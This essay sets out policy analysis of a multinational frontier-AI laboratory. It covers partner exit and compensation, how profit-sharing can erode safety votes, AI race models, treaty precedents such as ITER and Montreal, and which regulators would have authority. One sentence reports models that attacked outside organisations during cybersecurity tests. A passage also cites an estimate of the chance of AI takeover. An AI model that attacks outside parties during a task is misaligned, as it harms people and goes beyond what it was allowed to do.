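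The partners need to agree on a compensation formula in advance, because they are unlikely to agree on one after a quarrel. Suppose a partner has paid €8 billion over two years: €5 billion for chips, €1 billion for buildings, and €2 billion for staff and electricity. If the project bought the chips and buildings at the start, and they lose value evenly over four and twenty years respectively, they are now worth €2.5 billion and €0.9 billion. A refund of the remaining value would be €3.4 billion, or 43% of what the partner paid. It would include nothing for the model, which may be the most valuable thing the project owns.

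That is a fair result for a partner that leaves because it has changed its mind. A partner that the host has shut out for no good reason should get the full €8 billion back with interest, plus its share of the model's value. The host would be more likely to pay if it had put up a deposit in a third country. But having to pay €8 billion wouldn't stop a government from shutting out a partner if it believed it was about to gain control of AGI, so compensation protects best against ordinary political quarrels.

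### Leaving, and what a departing partner keeps

Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, arbitration or compensation. ITER, the fusion reactor in France, has exit rules that an AI project could adapt. A partner may leave only after the treaty has been in force for ten years, and it must still pay its full share of construction. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also pay its share of the cost of dismantling it. The European Union, as host, may not withdraw.

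Ten years is far too long for AI, but the rule for the host rests on a good principle. A host that leaves takes the machines with it, so its departure is more like a seizure than an ordinary exit. For the other partners, a year's notice would usually give a government enough time to move its services to another model and the project enough time to find new money.

Leicht would make partners that leave early forfeit their equity. This would hold a coalition together, but it would be harsh if it also applied to a partner that others had forced out, and it would give the remaining members a reason to push someone out and divide the stake. The agreement should distinguish between three kinds of departure, for example like this:

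| Reason for leaving | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The partner chooses to go | Loses its equity if it leaves early | Service continues for a year |
| An independent panel finds a serious breach | Refund of remaining value, less any damage caused | Ends at once |
| The host or the others shut it out without cause | Full refund with interest, and its share of the model's value | Release from escrow of the latest model |

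Turkey would fall into the second row if a panel agreed that the S-400 was a danger, and it would have received something for its payments. The hard cases are those like Britain's departure from the EU, where a country does nothing hostile but no longer meets a condition of membership. The founders could let such a country keep the models it helped pay for but deny it access to later ones.

Releasing a model's weights from escrow to an unfairly excluded partner could lead to a leak if that partner can't protect them. The agreement could allow release only to a data centre that already meets the project's security standard. Otherwise, a third partner could run the model on the excluded country's behalf.

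Knowledge is the hardest return for a host to take back. Britain had no claim on American plants after 1946, but its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and remembered much of what they learned there, which helped them build a bomb in six years. Turkish firms likewise kept the skills they had gained from making F-35 parts. A small partner in an AI project might therefore do better to place fifty of its researchers in the central team than to negotiate for another percentage point of equity, although their knowledge would go out of date faster than a bomb designer's, perhaps within a year or two.

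A former partner may still have weights on its servers and engineers who know how the newest model works, and the remaining members can't check that it has deleted everything. Its duties to keep the project's secrets and to protect or destroy its copies of the weights should therefore outlast its membership. The project could hold back part of any refund for two years and pay it if inspectors found no breach.

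EFAI's founders have not yet published any exit rules, and Libnanews reports that they still have to set up the consortium and the laboratory. Exit rules would be easiest to agree on now, before any government knows whether it will host the machines or have to leave.

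## How bargaining over returns can weaken safety rules

When a project finishes a model that may be dangerous, its partners must decide whether to release it or wait while engineers look for a fix. If they wait, every partner loses part of the return it expected, whereas the harm from a release may fall mainly on others. Governments can also bargain away safety duties much earlier, while negotiating the treaty.

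### Who loses money by waiting

In an example with invented numbers, delaying a release would cost the project €10 billion in lost income and avert an expected €20 billion of harm, so the delay is worthwhile overall. Two of the partners would vote as follows.

| Share of returns | Share of harm | Loses by delay | Saves by delay | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 20% | €5.2 billion | €4 billion | Release |
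| 2% | 5% | €0.2 billion | €1 billion | Delay |

If r is a partner's share of the returns, h its share of the harm, C the cost of delay and H the expected harm that delay averts, the partner votes to delay when

h × H > r × C, or equivalently h ÷ r > C ÷ H.

Here C ÷ H is 0.5. The large partner's h ÷ r is lower, at 0.38, so it would vote to delay only if the expected harm were above €26 billion.

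The condition assumes that each government counts only its own money and harm, that all agree on C and H, and that nobody pays for votes. It also treats a 1% chance of losing €100 billion as equal to a certain loss of €1 billion. Real governments worry about blame and about their allies, which should make some of them more cautious. But they will disagree about H, and the partner with the most income at stake has a reason to believe the lowest estimate.

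Much of the harm could fall outside the partnership. The nine founders in Forethought's plan hold 67% of the equity but have about 9% of the world's population. If the €20 billion of harm fell evenly on everyone, waiting would spare the founders less than €2 billion of harm but lose them €6.7 billion. They might therefore agree unanimously to release the model, and changing the voting rules among them would not prevent it.

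Liability could. If the project had to compensate its victims and charged its owners by equity share, the large partner would owe 52% of €20 billion, or €10.4 billion, and would vote to delay. Compensation for only part of the harm could be enough. If the project covers a fraction λ of the harm, the large partner bears

λ × 10.4 + (1 − λ) × 4,

which exceeds its €5.2 billion loss once λ is above about 19%. The partners would have to pay into a fund beforehand, though, because a government facing a huge bill might refuse to pay. An EDIC, the EU's legal form for such consortia, normally limits its members' liability to what they contributed, which would weaken this incentive.

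The other partners could also pay the large partner to wait. If they bore the remaining 80% of the harm, the delay would be worth €11.2 billion to them, and the large partner would need only €1.2 billion to change its vote. But the payment would reward it for threatening to release a dangerous model, and it could repeat the threat with the next model.

### Exemptions in exchange for a signature

A government that the others badly need can ask for money, votes or an exemption from a safety duty. The exemption is tempting to grant because it doesn't appear in any budget. A country in the Netherlands' position could, for example, ask for its armed forces' models to be exempt from the project's tests.

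Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests and land absorb, as Barrett recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). The concession kept them in the treaty but reduced what it achieved. Canada's emissions in 2005 were still 30% above its target.

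An AI project could resist such demands by offering money or computing time instead, and by making every partner's returns depend on keeping the safety rules. Rules against oil pollution from tankers show how the second method can work. Until 1978 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where almost nobody could check, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Negotiators then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, according to a study quoted by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

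The AI equivalent would be to give new models and computing time only to sites with a current security certificate. The penalty has to outweigh what a partner gains by cheating. Suppose a government saves €50 million by skipping a security upgrade and has a 25% chance of being caught. It must then expect to lose at least €200 million if caught. If its access is worth €1 billion a year, a suspension of about two and a half months would be enough.

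Suspension works less well against the largest partner, because in Forethought's plan enforcement is a major decision and the United States can block it. To prevent that, suspension would have to start automatically when a certificate lapsed, without a vote. Kyoto's penalty failed for a related reason. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up its excess emissions plus 30% in the next period, but it also had to agree to its target for that period, so it could insist on an easy one.

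### Why perfect compliance may mean weak rules

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law noticed that governments nearly always keep their treaties, although few treaties carry penalties. They concluded that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill, and that help works better than punishment.

Downs and colleagues replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so they can comply without much enforcement. They call a treaty deep if it requires governments to act very differently from how they otherwise would, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger penalties because governments gain more by cheating.

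They illustrate this with two countries that each charge 100% tariffs. Under the numbers they assume, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

By this reasoning, a duty to test models before release would be shallow if the project's developers already tested them. A duty to withhold a finished model for six months would be deep, and partners might well break it if the agreement set no penalty for doing so. But Barrett warns that penalties can backfire, because governments that expect to face them may ask for weaker rules before signing.

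There is still some case for helping partners comply. A small partner may fail a security inspection because it can't hire enough specialists, and cutting off its money would make the shortage worse. Zaelke and Higdon (2006), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance*, find that appeals to self-interest and to a sense of obligation improve compliance more when governments combine them. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement has.

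They also suggest admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules, so that members can set stricter ones. For AI, this would favour starting with a few governments that already have strong security. But the rules wouldn't bind the countries left out, and a rival project might recruit them.

### Unanimity can make rules lax or strict

When every party must consent, the least willing party tends to decide how much the treaty requires. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a study of fisheries. *Enforcing International Law* (Victor, 1999) gives the example of a 1985 European agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, a target that several countries had met almost as soon as they signed.

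Whether a unanimity rule favours the most or least cautious government depends on what happens when they don't agree. Suppose five governments would accept at most a 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% chance that a model causes a serious accident. If the project has no safety limit until all five agree on one, the government that accepts 10% can refuse anything stricter. If the project can't release a model until all five agree, the government that accepts only 1% can hold out for that limit.

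The World Trade Organization (WTO) changed its default in this way in 1995. Under the earlier system, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Now a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it, including the winner. Downs and colleagues believe governments wouldn't have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the time without this change.

An AI project could likewise halt a release automatically unless enough partners approve it. In the example of the €10 billion delay, suppose the large partner has 52% of the votes and all the others want to wait. Forethought's two-thirds requirement for deploying a model would stop the release. If the treaty instead required a two-thirds vote to stop a release, the same votes would allow it to go ahead.

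Governments can find ways around a default, though. Appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body requires every member's consent, and the United States has blocked appointments. The body stopped working in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing. An AI project with a default halt would be less vulnerable to this tactic, because a partner that blocked the appointment of testers would also block every release.

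A halt on release wouldn't stop the partners from training the model further or using it for their own AI research, so the treaty would also need to make the project stop for approval at other points, such as before each tenfold increase in training compute. A default halt also shifts the bargaining from the vote to the tests, since a government that can't change the vote may push for different pass criteria.

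### When everyone is responsible

In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. No one was assigned a share of the cut, and by 2004 emissions had risen 32%. Barrett concludes that a target shared by everyone is no one's responsibility. But assigning responsibility isn't enough. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target individually, but all four missed it.

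Partners in an AI project may hesitate to raise an alarm even when any of them could. Suppose a government that raises one gives up 1 point of benefit, through lost contracts and annoyed allies, while every partner gains 5 points if somebody does. In a model the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985, each partner's chance of acting depends on how likely the others are to act. With two partners, each would stay silent 20% of the time, and nobody would raise the alarm in 4% of cases. With nine, those figures would rise to 82% and 16%.

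The project could reduce this danger by giving one named official the duty to halt work after certain warning signs, and by protecting that person from dismissal. National regulators could provide a further check.

Mutual suspicion may help too. Forethought expects governments in a coalition to check one another. Since 1991, for example, a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil has sent inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites. Forethought also argues that few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so a coalition is less likely than a single country to be led by someone who does.

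This kind of checking works best when one partner's gain is another's loss, as when a host secretly copies the weights. It is less reliable when all the partners would profit from the same mistake, such as releasing a model that could help criminals abroad. Suspicious governments may also hide information the others need, including evidence that a model behaved strangely at their own site.

### How the Montreal Protocol combined unequal duties with strong rules

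Unequal duties can still be strong. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from agreed essential uses. Developing countries that used little of them had until 2010, and rich countries paid for the change through a fund. The fund had provided over $3 billion by 2014, according to a meeting report from UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

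Barrett stresses that developing countries received more time and money but had to reach the same end-point. The concession therefore didn't permanently exempt anybody.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by requiring members to ban trade with them in the controlled chemicals. India had been planning to expand its CFC production. It joined in 1992, when its export market was shrinking and members were offering to pay for the phase-out, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes.

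Another reason is that members can vote to tighten the limits if they fail to reach consensus. A change needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. It then binds every member, even those that voted against it, normally after six months, so no single government can block a new cut until it gets something in return. Adding a new chemical is harder because governments must ratify an amendment, but the trade ban then applies to those that don't ratify it.

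In 1996, Downs and colleagues thought the treaty was not really demanding, because most of the emission cuts came before ratification. They quoted an earlier paper by Barrett suggesting that the treaty might have added little, but by 2008 Barrett argued that it had made a huge difference. Downs and colleagues' view fits the early cuts by rich countries that were already acting, but it doesn't explain why India gave up its expansion plans or why members kept tightening the rules for decades.

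It also helped that replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, that the damage threatened every country, and that the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. But an AI developer that withholds its best model usually has no equally profitable substitute to sell. Inspectors can also measure quantities of CFCs much more easily than a model's ability to help a hacker.

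The treaty's own enforcement was weak. Governments agreed most of the limits before they negotiated the procedure for handling violations, and Victor found that those who feared punishment then accepted only a mild procedure. Russia broke the rules in the 1990s and changed course only after outsiders to the procedure offered it large sums of money and threatened trade sanctions. An AI project should therefore settle its penalties at the same time as its safety duties, before any partner knows it is likely to breach those duties.

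It would be dangerous for an AI project to copy the ten extra years that Montreal gave developing countries to comply. A small country that used CFCs for ten more years added only a small amount to the total damage, but a thief could steal the whole model from a small partner that had ten more years to secure its copy of the weights. Poorer partners should get money to meet the security standard, but they should not hold the weights until they meet it. Montreal let a developing country report that it couldn't comply because the promised funding hadn't arrived, and suspended the compliance procedure until members met. An AI partner in that position should return the weights while it waits.

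### Fewer developers in a race

Bargaining inside the project can weaken safety rules, and competition with rival developers adds another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competition.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions slows it down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses

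s = µ ÷ (e × n), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

A team cuts its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the added risk of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, meaning that skipping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. The final column gives that chance when all teams know each other's capabilities.

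| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These are results of the formula, not forecasts, but their direction supports merging rival projects and reducing hostility between them, both of which Armstrong and colleagues recommend. However, adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters much more than taking risks, because a strong team is then more likely to win and has less reason to cut corners. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

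Applied to governments, the model implies that a shared project would be safer if it absorbed existing developers than if it became a new competitor. But a partnership that trailed far behind might do little harm, because when all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two affects the leader's precautions. The partnership would matter more if the leaders overestimated its capabilities.

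In the model, openness also adds danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. But partners in a shared project need to know what the others are doing to check that they are keeping their promises. Governments could share test results and security records with inspectors while withholding detailed progress reports from competitors.

In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one commenter argues that some safety work makes an AI more useful, which would give developers a commercial reason to do it. Another suggestion in the discussion is to add a regulator. In 2020 The Anh Han and colleagues published a different race model that included penalties for unsafe behaviour. They found that regulation helped only under some conditions, and that the time needed to win made a large difference. When developers could win quickly, those that ignored safety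 tended to do better than those that didn't.

A merger would solve only part of the problem. The model treats each team as one decision-maker, but one partner in a merged project would still receive 52% of the returns and bear 20% of the harm. That partner would lose less by waiting because no rival could take its customers, but it would still lose income. Forethought also proposes that the project train models perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise build, to secure a clear lead. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for more control over the pace.

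### Does a joint laboratory distract from a treaty?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should first agree on red lines, meaning things no AI developer may do, and then create an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The essay considers several meanings of "CERN for AI". It argues that merging all the leading companies and pausing development would help safety, but that the companies' heads would never agree. It also argues that a new laboratory without a pause would remain two or three generations behind, and that a research centre with no power to enforce rules wouldn't change anyone's incentives.

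The argument assumes that a lack of political will and enforcement limits safety more than a lack of research does. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports this with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He put the chance of AI taking over at about 45% if companies made today's modest efforts and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. This is one researcher's tentative judgement, and he has since revised it to show a smaller reduction in risk. Part of the reduction comes from giving technical researchers more time, so the estimate doesn't show that their work is unimportant.

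Supporters of a joint laboratory reply that a treaty on forbidden uses gives governments little say in how a model learns its behaviour. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that developers can reward honesty during training and avoid reinforcing bad behaviour, and that countries which only buy models leave these choices to others. They cite incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. But they concede that a partnership wouldn't favour safety by default. A safer model from one laboratory doesn't stop other developers from building dangerous ones.

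Some proposals combine the two approaches. *We can prevent AI disaster* proposes a Multilateral AGI Consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with others legally barred from such work. Forethought's project would also restrict rival training, and would exclude countries that broke the limits from AI-related trade. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company joined, and that he had long hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI approached. The LessWrong essay would also support a merger with a credible pause, so it disagrees with these plans mainly about whether they are achievable.

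The criticism is strongest when governments present a laboratory that lags behind the leading companies as a safety measure. EFAI could produce useful research, but it would have no authority over the companies whose models are most dangerous. Calling it a distraction is harder to justify, because that assumes the money and attention would otherwise go to a treaty. In a reply drafted with an AI model, the essay's writer says the IAEA idea appeals mainly to people concerned with safety, and the CERN idea to those concerned with European industry. If so, abandoning the laboratory might send the money to another industrial programme.

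The essay also cites the Montreal Protocol as a reason to reach a political agreement before building the institution. The protocol is a good precedent for tightening limits over time, but a poor one for postponing enforcement, because the delay let reluctant governments weaken it. Governments would also bargain over red lines much as they would over a joint project's safety rules. A state with a leading developer could demand an exemption for its armed forces, or refuse to sign unless the red lines banned only things it did not plan to do.

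## Which regulator has authority over the project

A company that builds a dangerous model answers to regulators and courts in the countries where it does business, whatever its shareholders have agreed. Governments that build a model together can sign a treaty that exempts the project from the authority of those regulators and courts. No outside body could then enforce the project's safety rules.

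### Why a treaty organisation may be out of reach

International organisations usually have legal immunity. Courts can't hear most cases against them or seize their property, and officials can't enter their buildings without permission. This stops a host state from controlling an organisation that belongs to all its members. Forkel-Wirth (2016) gives this reason for CERN's immunities in a presentation on its safety arrangements. Chatham House, a London policy institute, thinks the same status would shield a "CERN for AI" from political pressure. But immunity could also block orders from a government safety inspector.

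Courts have set some limits on international organisations' immunity. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted ESA's immunity against two contract workers, partly because they had other ways to pursue their complaint. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court gave international organisations only as much immunity as foreign governments, which people can generally sue over commercial activities. Selling access to a model would probably count as commercial. The American president can also withdraw an organisation's immunity by executive order, so a project in the United States would depend on the US government for its immunity.

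A regulator can stop a project before it causes harm, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterward. But the governments that own the project may also appoint the regulator and write its rules, and they would lose income if it delayed the project.

An organisation with immunity is still bound by the law, but may have legal duties that nobody can enforce against it. The founders of ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, dealt with this by keeping most of the immunity but making an exception for safety.

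### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER must obey its host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, health, the environment and sabotage under Article 14 of its founding treaty, the European Commission's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). The partners added this requirement because the work is nuclear, according to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*. ITER writes its own rules in other fields.

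France takes part through the European Union and isn't itself a party to the treaty, so it signed a separate headquarters agreement with ITER in 2007, which it published in the Journal officiel de la République française as *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008). Officials normally need the director-general's consent to enter ITER's premises, but the agreement treats that consent as given for inspections in a jointly planned programme. It provides for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, some unannounced, and allows more if inspectors have found a problem. If ITER breaks the safety rules and the two sides can't settle the matter by a deadline, French authorities can impose protective measures, which in an emergency include suspending operation. If the danger is serious and imminent, the authorities don't have to wait for the deadline.

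In 2013, before the reactor existed, the regulator, then called ASN, set a "hold point", a stage that ITER couldn't pass without approval. ITER has to weld together nine steel sectors to form the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped chamber that will contain the hot fuel. Joining the first two is hard to undo, as World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* explains.

ITER applied in February 2021 and hoped for approval by 1 February 2022. A week before that date ASN refused. The letter, ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022), gives these main grounds:

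- The first two sectors had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods for welding and checking them might not work.
- ITER's calculations for the concrete slab under the reactor left out recent design changes, the most severe earthquake and some combinations of loads. They also ignored known defects, including places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings.
- ITER expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than its design limit allowed, and its radiation maps didn't show that workers would be safe.
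- Engineers hadn't finished designing the radiation shielding.
- ITER was unsure how much radioactive material an accident could release, which might force changes to the systems that contain it.

These problems affected one another. Thicker shielding would protect workers but put more weight on the slab, so ASN wanted to see the finished design as a whole. It also told ITER not to do any work on the faulty sectors that would be hard to reverse, and suggested a design review with outside experts. AI developers face a similar difficulty, because a change that fixes one dangerous behaviour in a model may cause another.

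South Korea had made the two faulty sectors as part of its in-kind contribution. ASN didn't need a vote from the council of partners, which might have hesitated to reject expensive equipment from a paying member.

### What changed afterwards, and what it cost

The ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly hold point* described ASN's requests as a normal part of the process for a first-of-a-kind machine. But ASN wanted more than clarifications, and in its report on 2022 it asked for a new file with the final design.

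By then ITER had a second reason to stop. Corrosion had damaged cooling pipes on the thermal shields, the panels that keep heat away from the magnets. Engineers had to take a sector out of the reactor pit to repair it, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. Approval in February 2022 therefore wouldn't have kept assembly on schedule, and might have made things worse if ITER had welded sectors together before repairing the pipes.

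ITER began lowering repaired sectors into the pit in April 2025 and added the sixth of the nine in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*. It still needed permission to weld them. ASNR, formed in 2025 when ASN merged with its technical adviser, reported that ITER planned to apply again in 2026. Because ITER can't yet prove that the reactor will be safe for its whole life, it wants to make its case in stages, using what it learns in each for the next. ASNR carried out five inspections in 2025, the minimum in the original agreement, and found that ITER was paying too little attention to the effects of its many design changes.

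In April 2026 the regulator, ASNR, exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from the French rules for nuclear pressure equipment. Those rules were based on ordinary reactors, where high-pressure water puts the greatest load on the vessel. In ITER's vessel, magnetic forces matter far more, as Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) explains. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), which granted the exemption, also imposed other duties on ITER, such as setting a limit for flaws in the welds and paying an approved independent body to check manufacturing and installation.

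ITER's council expects the exemption to save time and money, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But ITER waited 13 months for it after making the request, and a frontier model could be out of date after a wait that long.

An amendment critical of ITER in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, puts the project's cost at €25 billion, compared with an initial estimate of €6.6 billion. It also says that in 2024 ITER's leaders expected another eight years of delay. The €6.6 billion matches the cap that EU governments put on Europe's own construction spending in 2010, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. ITER's 2024 plan added about €5 billion and moved the start of research to 2034. It is impossible to separate the regulator's effect on cost and delay from that of the repairs and redesign, which would have caused delay anyway.

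### CERN writes its own safety rules

CERN's machines cross the French-Swiss border, and for decades each country supervised its side differently. Faugier's *Operations at CERN under INB regulations* describes how France classed the large accelerators as "basic nuclear installations", the legal category it also uses for nuclear reactors. A joint agreement replaced the separate arrangements in September 2011, according to ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN’s facilities* (2011).

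Under the draft that CERN (2010) put to its Council, CERN may write its own radiation safety rules, and French and Swiss authorities then certify that those rules protect people as well as national law would.

| | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | French law | CERN's own, certified as equivalent to national law |
| Visits | Planned and unannounced inspections | Dates and topics agreed in advance, with extra visits if needed |
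| Before a critical step | The regulator can require its approval | CERN submits safety files for the authorities to certify |
| Stopping operation | French authorities can order it | Host states can ask for it |
| Ending the agreement | Lasts as long as the ITER treaty | Any party can leave with three years' notice |

CERN's arrangement is lighter and respects its independence, but it depends on two things that AI lacks. Radiation has established units and limits, so an official can judge whether one rule protects people as well as another, but there is no comparable measure for the danger of a frontier model. CERN can also switch off a beam, while an AI project can't recall a model's weights once someone has copied them, so a request to stop may come too late.

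### How the EU AI Act would apply

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, any company or public body that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

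EFAI could easily pass that threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 31 million GPU-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model. At that rate, EFAI would need about 8 million GPU-hours to reach the threshold, or 8% of the yearly allowance its founders are considering.

But the AI Act has several exclusions, including one for models that a laboratory develops and uses only for scientific research and one for most research and testing before release. EFAI could therefore train a very capable model and study it internally without these duties. If it published the weights, the research exclusion probably wouldn't help, because others could use the model for any purpose. Commercial activity is part of the legal test for placing a model on the market, so a non-profit could argue that publishing one for free doesn't meet the test. The argument would be weaker if its private partners planned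 to sell services based on the model.

The military exclusion covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A chatbot built only for an army would be outside the law, but the law would apply if the project sold the same model to hospitals. The exclusion refers to systems, so it is less clear how it affects a general-purpose model supplied only to armies.

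The exclusion for international organisations covers only their use of AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, provided they protect people's rights. It doesn't cover building a frontier model, so a treaty organisation that sold one in Europe would probably have the usual duties, though the Commission might be unable to enforce them.

| Legal form | Duties if it places a model on the EU market | Obstacle to enforcement |
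|---|---|---|
| Non-profit European company, as EFAI plans | Yes | No special immunity |
| EU joint undertaking | Yes | Protected premises, and the Commission helps to run it |
| Treaty organisation based in the EU | Probably | Immunity, unless the treaty makes an exception |
| American contractor | Yes | Mostly outside the EU, but the Commission can restrict sales in Europe |

The Centre for Future Generations prefers a joint undertaking to a treaty organisation, which it says would take too long to create. The Commission represents the EU on a joint undertaking's board, so it would both help direct the project and enforce the duties that apply to the project's models. An independent evaluator would reduce this conflict of interest, though the Commission would still decide what to do with the results.

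The fines would also have little effect on a project without much revenue. The maximum for EFAI would probably be €15 million, about 1.5% of its announced resources. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market would matter more.

### Would American state laws reach a government project?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to a "person" who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The Act therefore covers some of the period before release that the EU's research exclusions leave out.

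California couldn't apply this law to a laboratory run directly by the US government, because states can't regulate federal operations without Congress's consent. It would also struggle to apply it to a laboratory run by several governments, because American courts often presume that "person" excludes governments, and the laboratory might have immunity. If the partners funded the laboratory entirely through contributions, its lawyers could also argue that it had no revenue.

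If the partners instead hired a leading Californian company as a contractor, as Forethought proposes, the company would probably have to follow California's law even if it handed its model only to governments. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law because it singled out contractors at a federal nuclear site, but California's law treats federal contractors like other developers.

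California's law does not apply where its requirements strictly conflict with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. A federal contract that required secrecy could therefore override a reporting duty. It is unclear whether a contract with an international project would qualify, so the exemption might work only if the United States signed the contract itself. The developer may also remove information from its published documents to protect national security.

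New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Congress could override both states' laws. A project that relied on state law for its safety duties could then lose them even if none of its partners had voted for the change.

### Three ways to choose the rules

*Host-state law.* The partners could copy ITER and make the project obey the host's safety laws. This is the fastest method to set up when the host already has a competent regulator. It worked at ITER partly because the French regulator, ASN, was independent and France had no separate vote on ITER's council. In Forethought's project, the United States would own 52% and host half of the computing, so its regulators would be supervising a project in which their government had the largest financial interest. The other partners might also fear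 another order like the one that cut off foreign users in June 2026.

Under the French agreement, France pays if the cost of dismantling ITER rises because France has changed its own laws, while ITER pays for increases caused by its design or by new international standards. An AI project's host could likewise pay for delays caused by rules that only it had introduced. That would discourage the host from using safety law to put pressure on its partners, but it could also make the host reluctant to respond to a newly discovered danger.

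*A project-specific regulator.* The partners could create a regulator with rules written for frontier AI, which would avoid the kind of mismatch that put ITER's vessel in the wrong category. This would take time. CERN's talks with its hosts had lasted about 18 months when CERN described the coming agreement, and those talks only had to connect existing authorities. A new AI regulator would also compete with the project for the same few experts. Since the partners would appoint and fund the regulator, the treaty should give its head a fixed term and guarantee its budget, so that the partners couldn't punish it for an unwelcome decision.

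Following *the strictest partner's rules* seems the safest option, and it is easy when the rules differ only in a number. If one partner requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, the project reports within 72 hours. It works less well when countries regulate in different ways. France licenses the ITER fusion reactor as a nuclear installation, whereas Britain treats fusion machines like other non-nuclear uses of radioactive material, as Nuclear News reports. Some rules also contradict each other. If one partner required the project to publish its safety framework and another made publishing it a crime, the project could not obey both.

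Every legislature could also slow the project by tightening its own law. If each of nine partners had an independent 10% chance per year of passing a rule that causes a delay, the chance of at least one such rule in a given year would be 61%, compared with 10% if only the host state's law applied.

| Design | Cost to a partner that wants speed | Cost to a partner that wants secrecy |
|---|---|---|
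| Host-state law | Waits for a regulator that may not know the technology | The host's officials learn the project's secrets |
| Project-specific regulator | Waits for the partners to set it up | Inspectors from several countries learn them |
| Strictest partner's rules | Waits whenever any partner adds a stricter rule | Must accept the widest duties to report and publish |

A separate regulator looks better for a project led by the United States, because the host government would own too much of what it regulated. EFAI can rely more on existing law. Its laboratory will be a European company, so the AI Act should apply to general-purpose models that it places on the market, and its founders needn't ask for immunity. To cover the period before release, the founders could write a version of ITER's Article 14 into the laboratory's statutes. It would require the laboratory to meet the AI Act's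 systemic-risk duties as soon as a model's training passed 10^25 operations, even if only the laboratory's own researchers used the model.

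## Who may test the models, and what a bad result can stop

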